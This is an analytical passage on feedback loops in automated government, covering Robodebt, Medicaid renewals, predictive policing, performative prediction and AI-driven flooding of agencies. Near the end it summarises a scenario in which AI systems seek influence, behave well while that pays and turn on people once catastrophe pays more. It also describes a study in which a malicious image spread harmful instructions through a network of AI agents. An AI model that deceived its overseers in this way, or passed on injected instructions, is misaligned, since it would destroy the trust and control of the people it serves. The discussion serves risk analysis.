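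The loss of Medicaid coverage in 2023 is a clearer case of a single mistaken software rule. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States had kept people enrolled throughout the pandemic, and from April 2023 they could remove those who no longer qualified. Federal rules required states to first try to renew each person automatically, using data they already held. In about 30 states, however, the software checked whole households. If it could not renew a parent, it also required a form for the children, even though children often qualified at higher household incomes than their parents. If the family did not return the form, everyone in it could lose coverage.

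In August 2023 the federal regulator told states to check for this error, and in September the US health department announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. That figure excludes the millions of others who lost coverage that year over missing paperwork. No state's error caused another's. The correction took months rather than years, probably in part because a federal regulator could compare what the software did with a clear rule and require states to fix it.

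### Loops inside the failures

These cases contained some feedback loops, but they were weak or affected only part of the harm. When a recipient did not respond, Robodebt automatically added a one-off 10 per cent fee, which raised a debt of $2,600 to $2,860. Even if each fee had itself incurred a 10 per cent fee, the loop gain would have been only 0.1 and the debt would never have exceeded about $2,889.

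Michigan seized tax refunds and took money from wages to recover false debts. Malik and colleagues report that some people went bankrupt and that the accusations may have limited access to jobs and credit. A person who lost work as a result might have claimed unemployment benefits again and faced the same software. This would be a feedback loop, but as slow and narrow as the one in the parking-permit example. False accusations would multiply this way only if each caused more than one further accusation on average.

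A stronger feedback loop may have formed in Australia's call centres. The first letters left out the specialist helpline's number, so people called the general lines and waited longer. Staff often sent them back to the website that had confused them. One woman contacted the agency at least eight times in three months and said some of her calls had cut out.

This resembles the way repeated requests keep an overloaded computer service down. If half of all contacts fail and each failure leads to another contact, each problem takes two contacts on average. If seven in eight fail, it takes eight. Extra calls lengthen the queue, which can make more calls fail. Glenn's office had warned the department in 2015 that moving services online often generates further contacts. But this call-centre loop would delay corrections, not create the false debts, and no figures show how strong it was.

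The Dutch program could have formed a feedback loop if its results were used to update it. Officials who investigate flagged families more closely will find more errors among them, and those findings could lead the program to flag similar families more often. Critics describe the same pattern in predictive policing. Such a loop could run only as fast as officials finish investigations, so it would be unlikely to cause a collapse within minutes.

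### Did automation silence the complaints?

Niu proposes a different way that automation can make failures worse. In imperial China, ministers who controlled which documents reached the emperor could shape his decisions without taking his formal powers. Niu argues that software can now play a similar role by handling problems inside an agency and making them hard to contest, so that leaders don't learn of them until the harm is severe. Niu claims that Robodebt continued long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual system, but cites no evidence for this.

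Parts of the scheme discouraged complaints. Some people never received the first letter because the department sent it to an old address, and they learned of the debt only when a collection agency contacted them. Others did not know that they could enter their pay for each fortnight. One woman asked online for a reassessment and said she received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day confirming the debt. A staff member later recalculated the debt using her payslips, and it fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

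There were also few formal complaints. The Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The department had sent debt notices under the automated system to 126,571 people in 2016, roughly 380 for every complaint to the Ombudsman. Many others complained to the department or did not complain at all.

But warnings still reached the government. Complaints to the Ombudsman about the benefits agency as a whole rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the public inquiry, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, a few months after full automation began. iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* reports that a Senate committee recommended halting the scheme in 2017 and the government refused.

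Beach quotes the inquiry's finding that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The people in charge kept it running for almost three more years, despite many tribunal rulings against averaging and legal advice that the practice was unlawful. The inquiry also found that the responsible minister's media strategy had undermined the credibility of complaints.

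Even the Ombudsman did little to stop the scheme. Glenn criticised how the department treated recipients but concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. That conclusion deserves little weight, because the inquiry found that deception involving another department had influenced an Ombudsman's report on the scheme, apparently Glenn's.

Niu's comparison with a manual system is harder to test. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* cites the statistician Noel Cressie's view that human checks of real cases would have stopped the scheme almost at once. That is plausible if staff had compared the averages with payslips. But staff had already applied averaging by hand to 100,000 cases, and the government still went ahead with full automation. Manual processing would certainly have limited the number of debts, but it is much less clear that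 it would have led the government to abandon the rule.

Error correction was weakest at turning individual corrections into changes to the rule itself. A recipient who found old payslips or won at the tribunal could have a debt reduced or cancelled, but the software kept calculating other people's debts the same way. To fix this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended giving frontline staff better ways to report problems, publishing important tribunal rulings and bringing those rulings to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the agency normally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it.

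The Michigan case fits Niu's argument somewhat better. Malik and colleagues report that people appealed less often than expected because the procedure was confusing, and that hearings fell behind because there were so many accusations. The state auditor found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

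Niu also tested the wider argument on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. After a country's online public services improved, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, was less likely to contain any incident from that country the following year. A 0.1 improvement on a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that probability. The estimate is imprecise, and Niu accepts that better-run governments may simply have fewer failures. The database also covers failures unrelated to public agencies. Its entry for Robodebt includes ABC News' *Centrelink's debt recovery system lacks transparency and treated some customers unfairly* (2017).

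### Losing a damping loop

Complaints can act as a damping loop. A bad rule produces wrong decisions, people object, and officials change the rule. If objections stop affecting the rule, the mistakes continue, but this alone does not make them accelerate.

Suppose a new rule produces 10,000 wrong debts in its first month. The table compares an agency that responds to complaints by halving the number each month, one that ignores complaints, and one where an amplifying loop raises the number by 20 per cent each month.

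| Months since the rule began | Total wrong debts if complaints work | Total if the agency ignores complaints | Total with an amplifying loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 19,700 | 60,000 | 99,300 |
| 12 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 396,000 |
| 24 | 20,000 | 240,000 | 3.9 million |

Robodebt was closest to the middle case. It had 433,000 victims over 53 months, an average of about 8,000 a month, although the pace varied as the department expanded and changed the scheme. The Australian government could have reversed its decisions at any time, as Perrow would have expected of a welfare agency, but for years it did not.

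Losing a damping loop is more dangerous when an amplifying loop already exists. When two loops act on the same disturbance at the same speed, their gains add. An amplifying loop with a gain of 1.2 and a damping loop with a gain of −0.5 have a combined gain of 0.7, so a shock grows to about 3.3 times its original size and then stops growing. Without the damping loop, the gain is 1.2 and the shock keeps growing, as it does in a market that has lost its buyers.

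None of the four cases is known to have contained an amplifying loop that strong, and no agency suddenly stopped working, so they are poor evidence that automated administration is prone to sudden collapse. They are much better evidence that an agency can leave a known error uncorrected for years. Complaints that take years to change a rule could not stop an amplifying loop that took only days.

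## Feedback between public agencies and the people they decide about

Unlike Robodebt, where one false debt did not cause another, predictive policing produces results that affect the next day's results. A program uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and the police send patrols there. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next forecast.

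### Drug patrols in Oakland

Police records contain only the crimes that police know about. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police data on drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

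Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of such software, for every day of 2011. The algorithm assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of another nearby. It would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. The simulated patrols did not change the data, so this first test contained no feedback and the algorithm only reproduced the bias in the police records.

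To add the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city then grew wider than in the first test.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the loop does not depend on either point. Even if the records were representative at first, they would stop being so once patrols found extra crime in the places the algorithm had chosen. This is a good argument that the loop exists, but the loop's strength depends on the 20 per cent figure, which was assumed rather than measured.

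### How 11 per cent beats 10

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved mathematically where such a loop can end. In its model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

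If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck. Extra patrols in an area produce just enough extra finds to justify them, so the loop gain is exactly 1 and nothing corrects an accidental imbalance.

A small difference in crime rates leads to a much larger difference in patrols. If a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, the officer eventually patrols only B. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would spend 52.4 per cent of patrol time in B.

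Suppose, as a simplification, that a city starts with equal patrols and then divides them in proportion to the crimes found in the previous round. In the first round, police find 10 per cent more crime in B, so B gets 10 per cent more patrols in the second. B's higher crime rate then adds another 10 per cent in each later round.

| Rounds completed | Patrols in B for each patrol in A | Share of patrols in B |
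|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 7 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 24 | 9.8 | 91% |
| 48 | 97 | 99% |

If each round lasts a year, B takes 24 years to reach 91 per cent. If the program uses only the previous month's records, B takes two years. The basic urn is slower still because it never discards a ball. Starting with 100 balls of each colour, it would typically need about 300,000 recorded crimes before B had twice as many balls as A. The proof establishes where this kind of "runaway" loop ends, but reaching that point can take longer than any police force has existed.

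Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model to two Oakland areas. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7 per cent of their time in the area with more crime. When the model used only crimes that police found, that share moved towards 100 per cent. If residents' reports count for half of the data, their formula gives about 60 per cent, assuming that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm instead of the urn model, the forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

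Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that discards recorded crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose police make 900 patrols in A and 100 in B, and one patrol in ten finds a crime in either place. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, which makes A look nine times as bad. If the program ignores 90 per cent of the recorded crimes from A and 10 per cent of those from B, nine remain from each.

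In simulations of PredPol's algorithm, uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next, while corrected ones fluctuated around the right split. A police force could use this method without knowing how a vendor's software works, because it changes only the input data. However, it discards a lot of information, 82 of 100 records in the example. It also cannot detect whether officers overlook more crime in one area than in another, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail if they do.

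### Tests in Baltimore and Los Angeles

The loop is less regular with real crime data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older method that maps where past crimes cluster. It simulates 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions.

Both PredPol and hot-spot maps had feedback loops, so a city that replaced its maps with PredPol would not be introducing feedback for the first time. With PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight tests. The same happened in six tests with maps based on one month of crime, and in three with maps based on a longer history. PredPol was nevertheless more accurate on average than either kind of map in most of the tests, and it spread patrols more evenly.

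The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. Patrols mostly shifted towards white neighbourhoods when the researchers used all crimes, but PredPol shifted them towards black neighbourhoods when they used only aggravated assaults. The imbalance sometimes shrank temporarily as the pattern of reported crime changed, which does not happen in the urn model.

The simulation did not allow patrols to deter crime. If patrols do deter crime, sending them where crime is forecast reduces crime there, so the loop has a damping effect as well as an amplifying one. Deterrence probably matters more for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people.

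*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports the main field evidence, a randomised trial in Los Angeles. An algorithm chose where to send patrols on some days, and human analysts chose on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two sets of days. This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did. The trial provides little evidence about feedback, because it compared algorithm days with analyst days and did not track how patrols became concentrated over long use. Mohler helped to develop PredPol's method, so he had an interest in the result.

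### Models that change what they predict

Policing is one example of a wider problem, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy for a model that no longer fits the data is to retrain it on newer data, but the old model has influenced those data too. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model.

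They assume that each retraining finds the model with the smallest average loss, a measure of its error, on the data that the previous model produced. The process is certain to settle if

ε < γ/β

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | The most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model |
| β (smoothness) | The most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the model |
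| γ (strong convexity) | How sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards around the best model |

If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best model by at most εβ/γ. So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition requires it to be below 1.

For example, suppose a benefits agency predicts what percentage of a district's claims contain errors, and checks claims more closely where the prediction is higher. Routine checks find errors in 4 per cent of claims. Each percentage point in the prediction leads to closer checks that find errors in another 0.5 per cent of claims, so ε is 0.5. If the agency measures loss by squared error, β and γ are equal and the loop gain is also 0.5. Successive models predict 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 per cent, and the predictions settle at 8. If each point added 1.2 percentage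 points instead, the predictions would be 4, 8.8, 14.6 and 21.5 per cent, and would keep rising until the agency had found all the errors or had no more staff to look for them.

Retraining can settle even when the loop gain limit is above 1. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. When applicants responded weakly, retraining settled, even in some cases where the condition did not hold. When they responded strongly, the model swung back and forth between retrainings. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research, points out that the guarantee disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. The assumption about γ excludes many modern models, including neural networks, because their loss usually has many dips rather than a single bowl shape.

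Data that the model does not affect make the feedback loop safer. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least 40 per cent of the data are unaffected, the upper bound on the loop's gain falls to 60 per cent of its former value. Residents' reports have a similar effect in the policing model.

Retraining can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, even though the limit on the gain is below 1. The benefits agency has a milder version of this problem. Its prediction of 8 per cent matches its records perfectly, so an accuracy test would not show that half of the recorded errors were found only because of the prediction. If another district started with the same true error rate but looser checks, its claimants would appear more honest.

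### AI agents and floods of requests

In the previous examples, an agency's software affects people, and their reactions or the resulting records affect the software. AI tools now also let people send agencies far more material than before. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. The flooding is quantitative if the number of requests rises and qualitative if their complexity rises. The paper's definition of an agent includes an ordinary chatbot that can search the web, even if a person reads and sends everything it writes.

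They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and tax. A language model suggested 2,288 services that might be affected, and other models gathered and reviewed evidence. A human reviewer made the final decisions. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

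Only 84 cases from 11 countries met all three requirements. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Requests became more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent, with half showing both. In 87 per cent, the cause was people using language models to write text with little effort, while generally handling the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no evident use of more advanced agents, such as those that navigate government websites on their own.

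The caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55 per cent in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-written claims. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) reports that complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, a rate of doubling about every two years.

Longer complaints can burden agencies as much as a greater number of them. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, cites an organisation of local government lawyers in Britain that says most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest known complaint ran to about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5 per cent above the previous record.

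The study provides stronger evidence that officials in many countries see a problem than that AI caused any particular surge. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Officials can also recognise AI-written prose more easily than a short form that AI filled in, which may explain why qualitative flooding appears so common. Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't support causal claims or an estimate of how widespread flooding is.

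A flood of requests is a feedback loop only if its effects on the agency lead to more requests. If a chatbot helps a million people claim a benefit once, the agency has more work, but its delays do not create further claims. Many of the extra requests may also be justified. Cheap help with complaints could have been useful to people who had to use old payslips to contest a false debt. But the UK's information regulator says that long, repetitive AI-written requests make it hard for staff to tell what the applicant wants. Too many such requests could weaken the damping loop through which complaints lead officials to correct a bad rule.

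### A backlog that creates its own work

Flooding becomes a feedback loop if people or their agents file again because they are still waiting. Suppose an agency can clear 1,000 cases a day and receives 950 new ones. Each waiting case also leads to an average of 0.02 repeat filings a day, so one applicant in 50 files again on any given day. Staff have to process a repeat like any other case. If the backlog is *B*, it changes each day by

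950 + 0.02*B* − 1,000 = 0.02 × (*B* − 2,500)

The backlog shrinks to nothing if it starts below 2,500 cases and grows without limit if it starts above that. The excess over 2,500 grows by 2 per cent a day, so it doubles about every 35 days.

If an agency with no backlog loses its computers for two days, about 1,900 cases will be waiting when they come back, and the agency will recover. If it loses them for three days, about 2,900 cases will be waiting, and the backlog will keep growing after the repair. This is a very slow metastable failure. At the threshold between recovery and growth, a case waits two and a half days and leads to an average of only 0.05 repeat filings, but that is enough to raise daily filings from 950 to 1,000, which uses up the agency's spare capacity.

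Now suppose AI agents refile for applicants an average of 0.5 times a day per waiting case. The threshold falls to 100 cases, about the number that arrive in one hour of an eight-hour working day. The excess grows by half each day and doubles in under two days. The table compares the two rates for an agency that starts with 3,000 waiting cases.

| Days | Backlog at 0.02 repeats a day | Backlog at 0.5 repeats a day |
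|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 7 | 3,070 | 49,600 |
| 14 | 3,160 | 847,000 |
| 35 | 3,500 | Billions, if nothing intervenes |

At the lower rate, managers have time to respond with ordinary measures. Even after 35 days, the agency could reverse the growth by clearing 1,021 cases a day, about 2 per cent more than usual, which it might manage through overtime. At the higher rate, it would need to clear more than 25,000 cases a day after one week.

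These rates are invented, and Schmitz and colleagues do not report how often people or agents file again. For a rough comparison, the Australian woman who contacted the benefits agency at least eight times in three months did so about 0.09 times a day, but that is one frustrated person's rate, not an average.

The example also counts every repeat as new work. If software recognised nine in ten repeats and attached them to the original case with no extra work, each waiting case would add 0.05 cases' worth of work a day instead of 0.5. The threshold would rise to 1,000 cases and the doubling time to about two weeks. If the software recognised every repeat, there would be no threshold, and the backlog would shrink by 50 a day whatever its size. Some applicants would also give up, which would slow the growth.

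### Which loops could become sudden

Feedback in predictive policing causes a slow drift. The forecast can change only after officers have patrolled and recorded what they found, and each day's records are a small part of the data. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol's algorithm used the previous 180 days of records. The distribution of patrols is likely to become increasingly unfair, but a police force has months to compare what its officers find with what residents report.

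Feedback through retrained models is slow for a similar reason. Loan applicants need weeks or months to change their credit records, and many public agencies work with annual tax data. It could speed up if an agency retrained its model every day on applications that AI agents had rewritten to suit the previous version.

Repeat filing is the most likely of these loops to become sudden, because agents can refile without waiting for anything to happen in the physical world. Schmitz and colleagues list capabilities that could contribute, such as checking on a case, meeting deadlines and responding to a rejection without human involvement. But the surges they document have grown over months or years, and they conclude that "acute operational collapse appears unlikely".

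Their main reason is that governments can reduce demand quickly by charging fees, limiting how much each applicant can submit or closing online channels. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation. Such measures can act as absorbers even when hiring staff or improving software would take years. But they are hardest to use where people need the service most. Many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications, courts often have to consider every claim, and closing a website mainly shuts out people who cannot easily apply another way. Limits on each applicant are fairer, but agencies need a reliable way to identify who is applying.

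Agencies' use of AI could relieve a backlog or speed up the loop. In a quarter of the 84 cases, governments responded to flooding with AI tools, mostly for single steps such as sorting comments. Suppose an agency goes further and lets software decide appeals within minutes, and the software refuses 80 per cent of them. If an applicant's agent answers every refusal with one new appeal, the loop gain is 0.8 and each original appeal leads to an average of five appeals, counting the original. If the agent answers with both an appeal and a complaint, and the software treats them the same way, the gain is 1.6 and the number of filings doubles in less than two rounds. A rule that allowed only one new filing after each refusal would bring the gain back to 0.8.

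## The argument that AI-run institutions could collapse suddenly

A loop of refusals and appeals could overload one agency. Some writers go further and claim that institutions that rely on AI could suddenly fail together, much as prices fell in May 2010.

The idea is at least a decade old. Karppi (2015), in *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms*, discussed two market falls that followed tweets, including the one after the false report about the White House, and warned of flash crashes "in all levels of our networked culture". Karppi asked readers to imagine the same uncertainty in law enforcement or public-sector decisions, but did not explain how one wrong official decision would lead to another.

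In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested how such a collapse could happen. Machine-learning systems are most reliable in conditions that resemble their training data. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could change those conditions and cause a few automated systems to fail. Their failures would make conditions even less familiar for other systems, which would then fail too, and frightened people would add to the disruption. This feedback loop amplifies the unfamiliarity of conditions, as one in a market would amplify a fall in price. Christiano thought that society might eventually depend on its machines too heavily to recover.

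Christiano's full scenario also assumes that some AI systems will seek influence for themselves, behave well while that gains them influence, and stop once a catastrophe would gain them more. This assumption is much stronger, and the cascade could happen without it. One objection to it is that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose in a general breakdown. In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would align AI systems with human intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

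Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that competition rewards AI agents that act faster than their human overseers. They therefore expect more instability wherever fast agents become common. They acknowledge that research on such dynamics has mostly used simple systems in small, abstract games.

Chiodo and Müller (2025) extend the term "flash crash" furthest. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, they argue that flash crashes could happen wherever algorithms interact rapidly, including in power grids, traffic, logistics and online platforms. But they apply the term to almost any large problem that grows quickly. Their examples include Knight Capital, whose losses did not depend on a feedback loop, so some of their evidence concerns fast errors in general.

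### Five premises

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step for public institutions. A complete version needs roughly five premises:

1. Governments are handing public decisions to systems that act without a person reviewing each case.
2. The systems' outputs feed one another, and under some conditions the loop gain exceeds 1.
3. The systems respond alike, because they share models, suppliers or rules.
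4. The loops run faster than people can correct them.
5. Nothing absorbs the damage or reverses it afterwards.

The conclusion is that agencies could stop making usable decisions for most of the people who depend on them within hours or days.

A collapse can happen even when the systems respond differently. The two booksellers on Amazon followed different rules, and their prices still rose out of control. Similar responses mainly make a collapse more likely, because they raise the loop gain and leave no unaffected agency to take over the work.

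The premises are also not independent, because one staffing decision can make three of them more likely. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers loses the people who reviewed each case, might have noticed a loop in time, and could have done the work by hand. So if each premise had an even chance of being true, the chance of all five being true could be higher than the roughly 3 per cent it would be if they were unrelated.

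### What governments have handed over

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) listed 3,611 uses of AI at 56 federal agencies in its 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

Many of these were still plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, almost exactly half. That figure includes pilots, so fewer than half were probably in full operation. The news site FedScoop also found that most uses were in the pilot stage or earlier. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both new uses and better reporting, along with an unusually large increase at NASA. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the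 federal government* adds that the scale and pace of adoption vary significantly between agencies.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports 445 "high-impact" uses from the same inventory, about an eighth of the total. This category broadly covers AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems and give people a way to appeal. But *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tabulation, found that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had stated nothing. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether the safeguard is in place.

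Agencies also have some freedom in deciding which AI uses count as high-impact. The Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes advice from the government's personnel office that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact.

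Even a perfect count of AI uses would leave the first premise uncertain, because it would treat a tool that summarises documents the same as a system that stops payments. Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* that the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 systems, some of which help to process benefits. Those systems may still leave the decisions to a person. But a list of AI uses does not reliably cover ordinary software, which can also make decisions without review. The programs behind Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings did so using only fixed rules.

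Human review seems to be getting harder to maintain. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Caputo describes federal agencies losing expert staff just as the government tells them to adopt AI faster. Agencies are also using AI more to write regulations, and Newhouse reports concern that they will find their decisions harder to explain and defend (2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

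The first premise has therefore been true of some benefit and fraud decisions for more than a decade, and it will probably become true of more. But the figures cover only the US, and they do not show that AI already makes most important public decisions without human review.

### What could carry a shock between agencies

The second premise has much less support. Nobody in this debate has measured the loop gain between public agencies or documented a case in which it exceeded 1.

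Chiodo and Müller instead count possible interactions. *N* systems form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of possible pairs in the US inventory rose from about 1.5 million to 6.5 million in a year. Chiodo and Müller also calculate that if a public register revealed 10 per cent of hidden systems, the number of pairs in which both systems were hidden would fall by 19 per cent. They suggest that governments could start by registering only their own systems.

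But most of these pairs will never interact. A program that schedules repairs at a laboratory has nothing to exchange with one that checks pension claims. If each of the 3,611 systems exchanged data with three others, there would be about 5,400 links, and doubling the number of systems would only double the number of links. The formula also doesn't show whether a link amplifies a disturbance or damps it.

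Experiments with language models show how errors can build up between systems. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested whether a model could still answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A case file could lose accuracy in the same way if several agencies' software summarised it in turn. But the later summaries would not feed back into the earlier ones, so errors would stop building up after the last summary.

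Another study that Hammond and colleagues describe comes closer to a gain above 1. In a network of up to a million AI agents, a single malicious image caused agents to pass harmful instructions to others during routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if every compromised agent compromises one more in each round, a million agents would be compromised in about 20 rounds. But an attacker had to design the image to spread, and the agents exchanged content freely. Government systems that exchange only a few fixed items, such as a name and a date of birth, would be much harder to infect.

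The strongest objection to the second premise is that agencies do not share a signal like a market price. In May 2010, a single sale took only a fraction of a second to change the price that every trading program read. An error in one person's tax record does not affect the next person's case, even if ten agencies consult that record.

A disturbance can reach everyone only if it changes something everyone uses. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a newspaper-style column, describes how this might happen in July 2028. A bug stops a major internet provider, and companies' AI agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers misclassify the surge in demand as a cyberattack and turn customers away. Companies then switch on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power companies impose blackouts.

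The story is fiction, but it partly answers the objection, because shared computing capacity and electricity connect its agents even without a common price. Amazon's 2025 outage showed that cloud customers can lose service at the same time, and public agencies that rent from the same provider would have the same weakness. But the damaging feedback loops in that outage ran inside Amazon's own systems and didn't require one agency's decisions to affect another's. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt a cascade of wrong decisions, but a much weaker reason to doubt a cascade of overloaded computers.

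### Shared models and different duties

It is hard to find out how many agencies rely on the same AI models. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) treats listing every use of off-the-shelf commercial products as impracticable. Unless a use is high-impact, agencies only have to certify that certain common uses exist, and the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt even from that. Off-the-shelf products are also the ones agencies are most likely to have in common, so the inventory of AI uses is least complete for the products most relevant to the third premise.

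The indirect evidence is stronger. Hammond and colleagues point out that only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced models, so a few similar models will probably power many agents. Buying models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors, since those models often make the same mistakes. Separate governments can also make the same mistake without advanced AI, as the Medicaid errors in about 30 US states showed.

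Agencies that use identical models still have different legal duties. Suppose a shared model wrongly classifies a man as having moved abroad. The tax agency might ask him for a final return, the benefits agency might stop his payments, and the health service might remove him from a doctor's list. He would be in serious trouble, but these actions do not add up the way sales do in a falling market, where every sale pushes down the same price.

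Having different duties gives agencies less protection against failing together if they all adopt the same precaution. The agencies that pay tax refunds, pensions and business loans do different jobs, but all three may withhold money when an identity check fails. In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers, shared rules for reducing risk harmed the market as a whole more than shared opinions about stocks did. The closest equivalent in government would be a common rule for when to stop payments.

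### A hypothetical loop between three agencies

In a hypothetical country, an identity agency issues the digital identity that people need to deal with the government. The tax and benefits agencies run fraud-detection software, and all three agencies act on one another's warnings, or risk flags, without human review.

A faulty update leads the identity agency to suspend 1,000 honest people. The tax agency's software then flags 2,000 returns from other people who share an address, employer or bank account with someone suspended. The benefits agency's software stops 1,600 claims connected with those returns. The identity agency's software treats the stopped claims as evidence of fraud and suspends another 1,200 people. One trip round the loop has produced 1.2 new mistaken suspensions for each original one, so the gain is 1.2.

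| Trips round the loop | Total people suspended by mistake | Time if a trip takes three days | Time if a trip takes one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Start | Start |
| 5 | 9,900 | 15 days | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 32,000 | 30 days | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 225,000 | 60 days | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 1.4 million | 90 days | 30 minutes |

The table assumes that the software always finds new people to flag. If it followed only shared addresses, and every household had three members, the original error could reach at most 3,000 people. The error could spread much further if the software also followed shared employers, because one large employer connects thousands of households.

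If the links did not run out first, the loop would most probably stop at the benefits agency, provided the agency had to notify people and consider their replies before stopping a payment. Suppose 40 per cent of the people notified clear their names in time. The agency then stops 96 claims instead of 160, which leads to 72 new suspensions instead of 120. The gain falls to 0.72, and the total ends at about 3,600 people. Even if only one person in six succeeded, the gain would fall to 1 and the number of new mistakes would stop rising from one trip around the loop to the next.

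This works only if the benefits agency waits for the replies before telling the identity agency. Suppose its software sends the flag immediately and the notice period delays only the loss of payment. People then keep their money for a few more weeks, but the loop runs as fast as before. A lawyer checking whether each claimant received proper notice would find nothing wrong.

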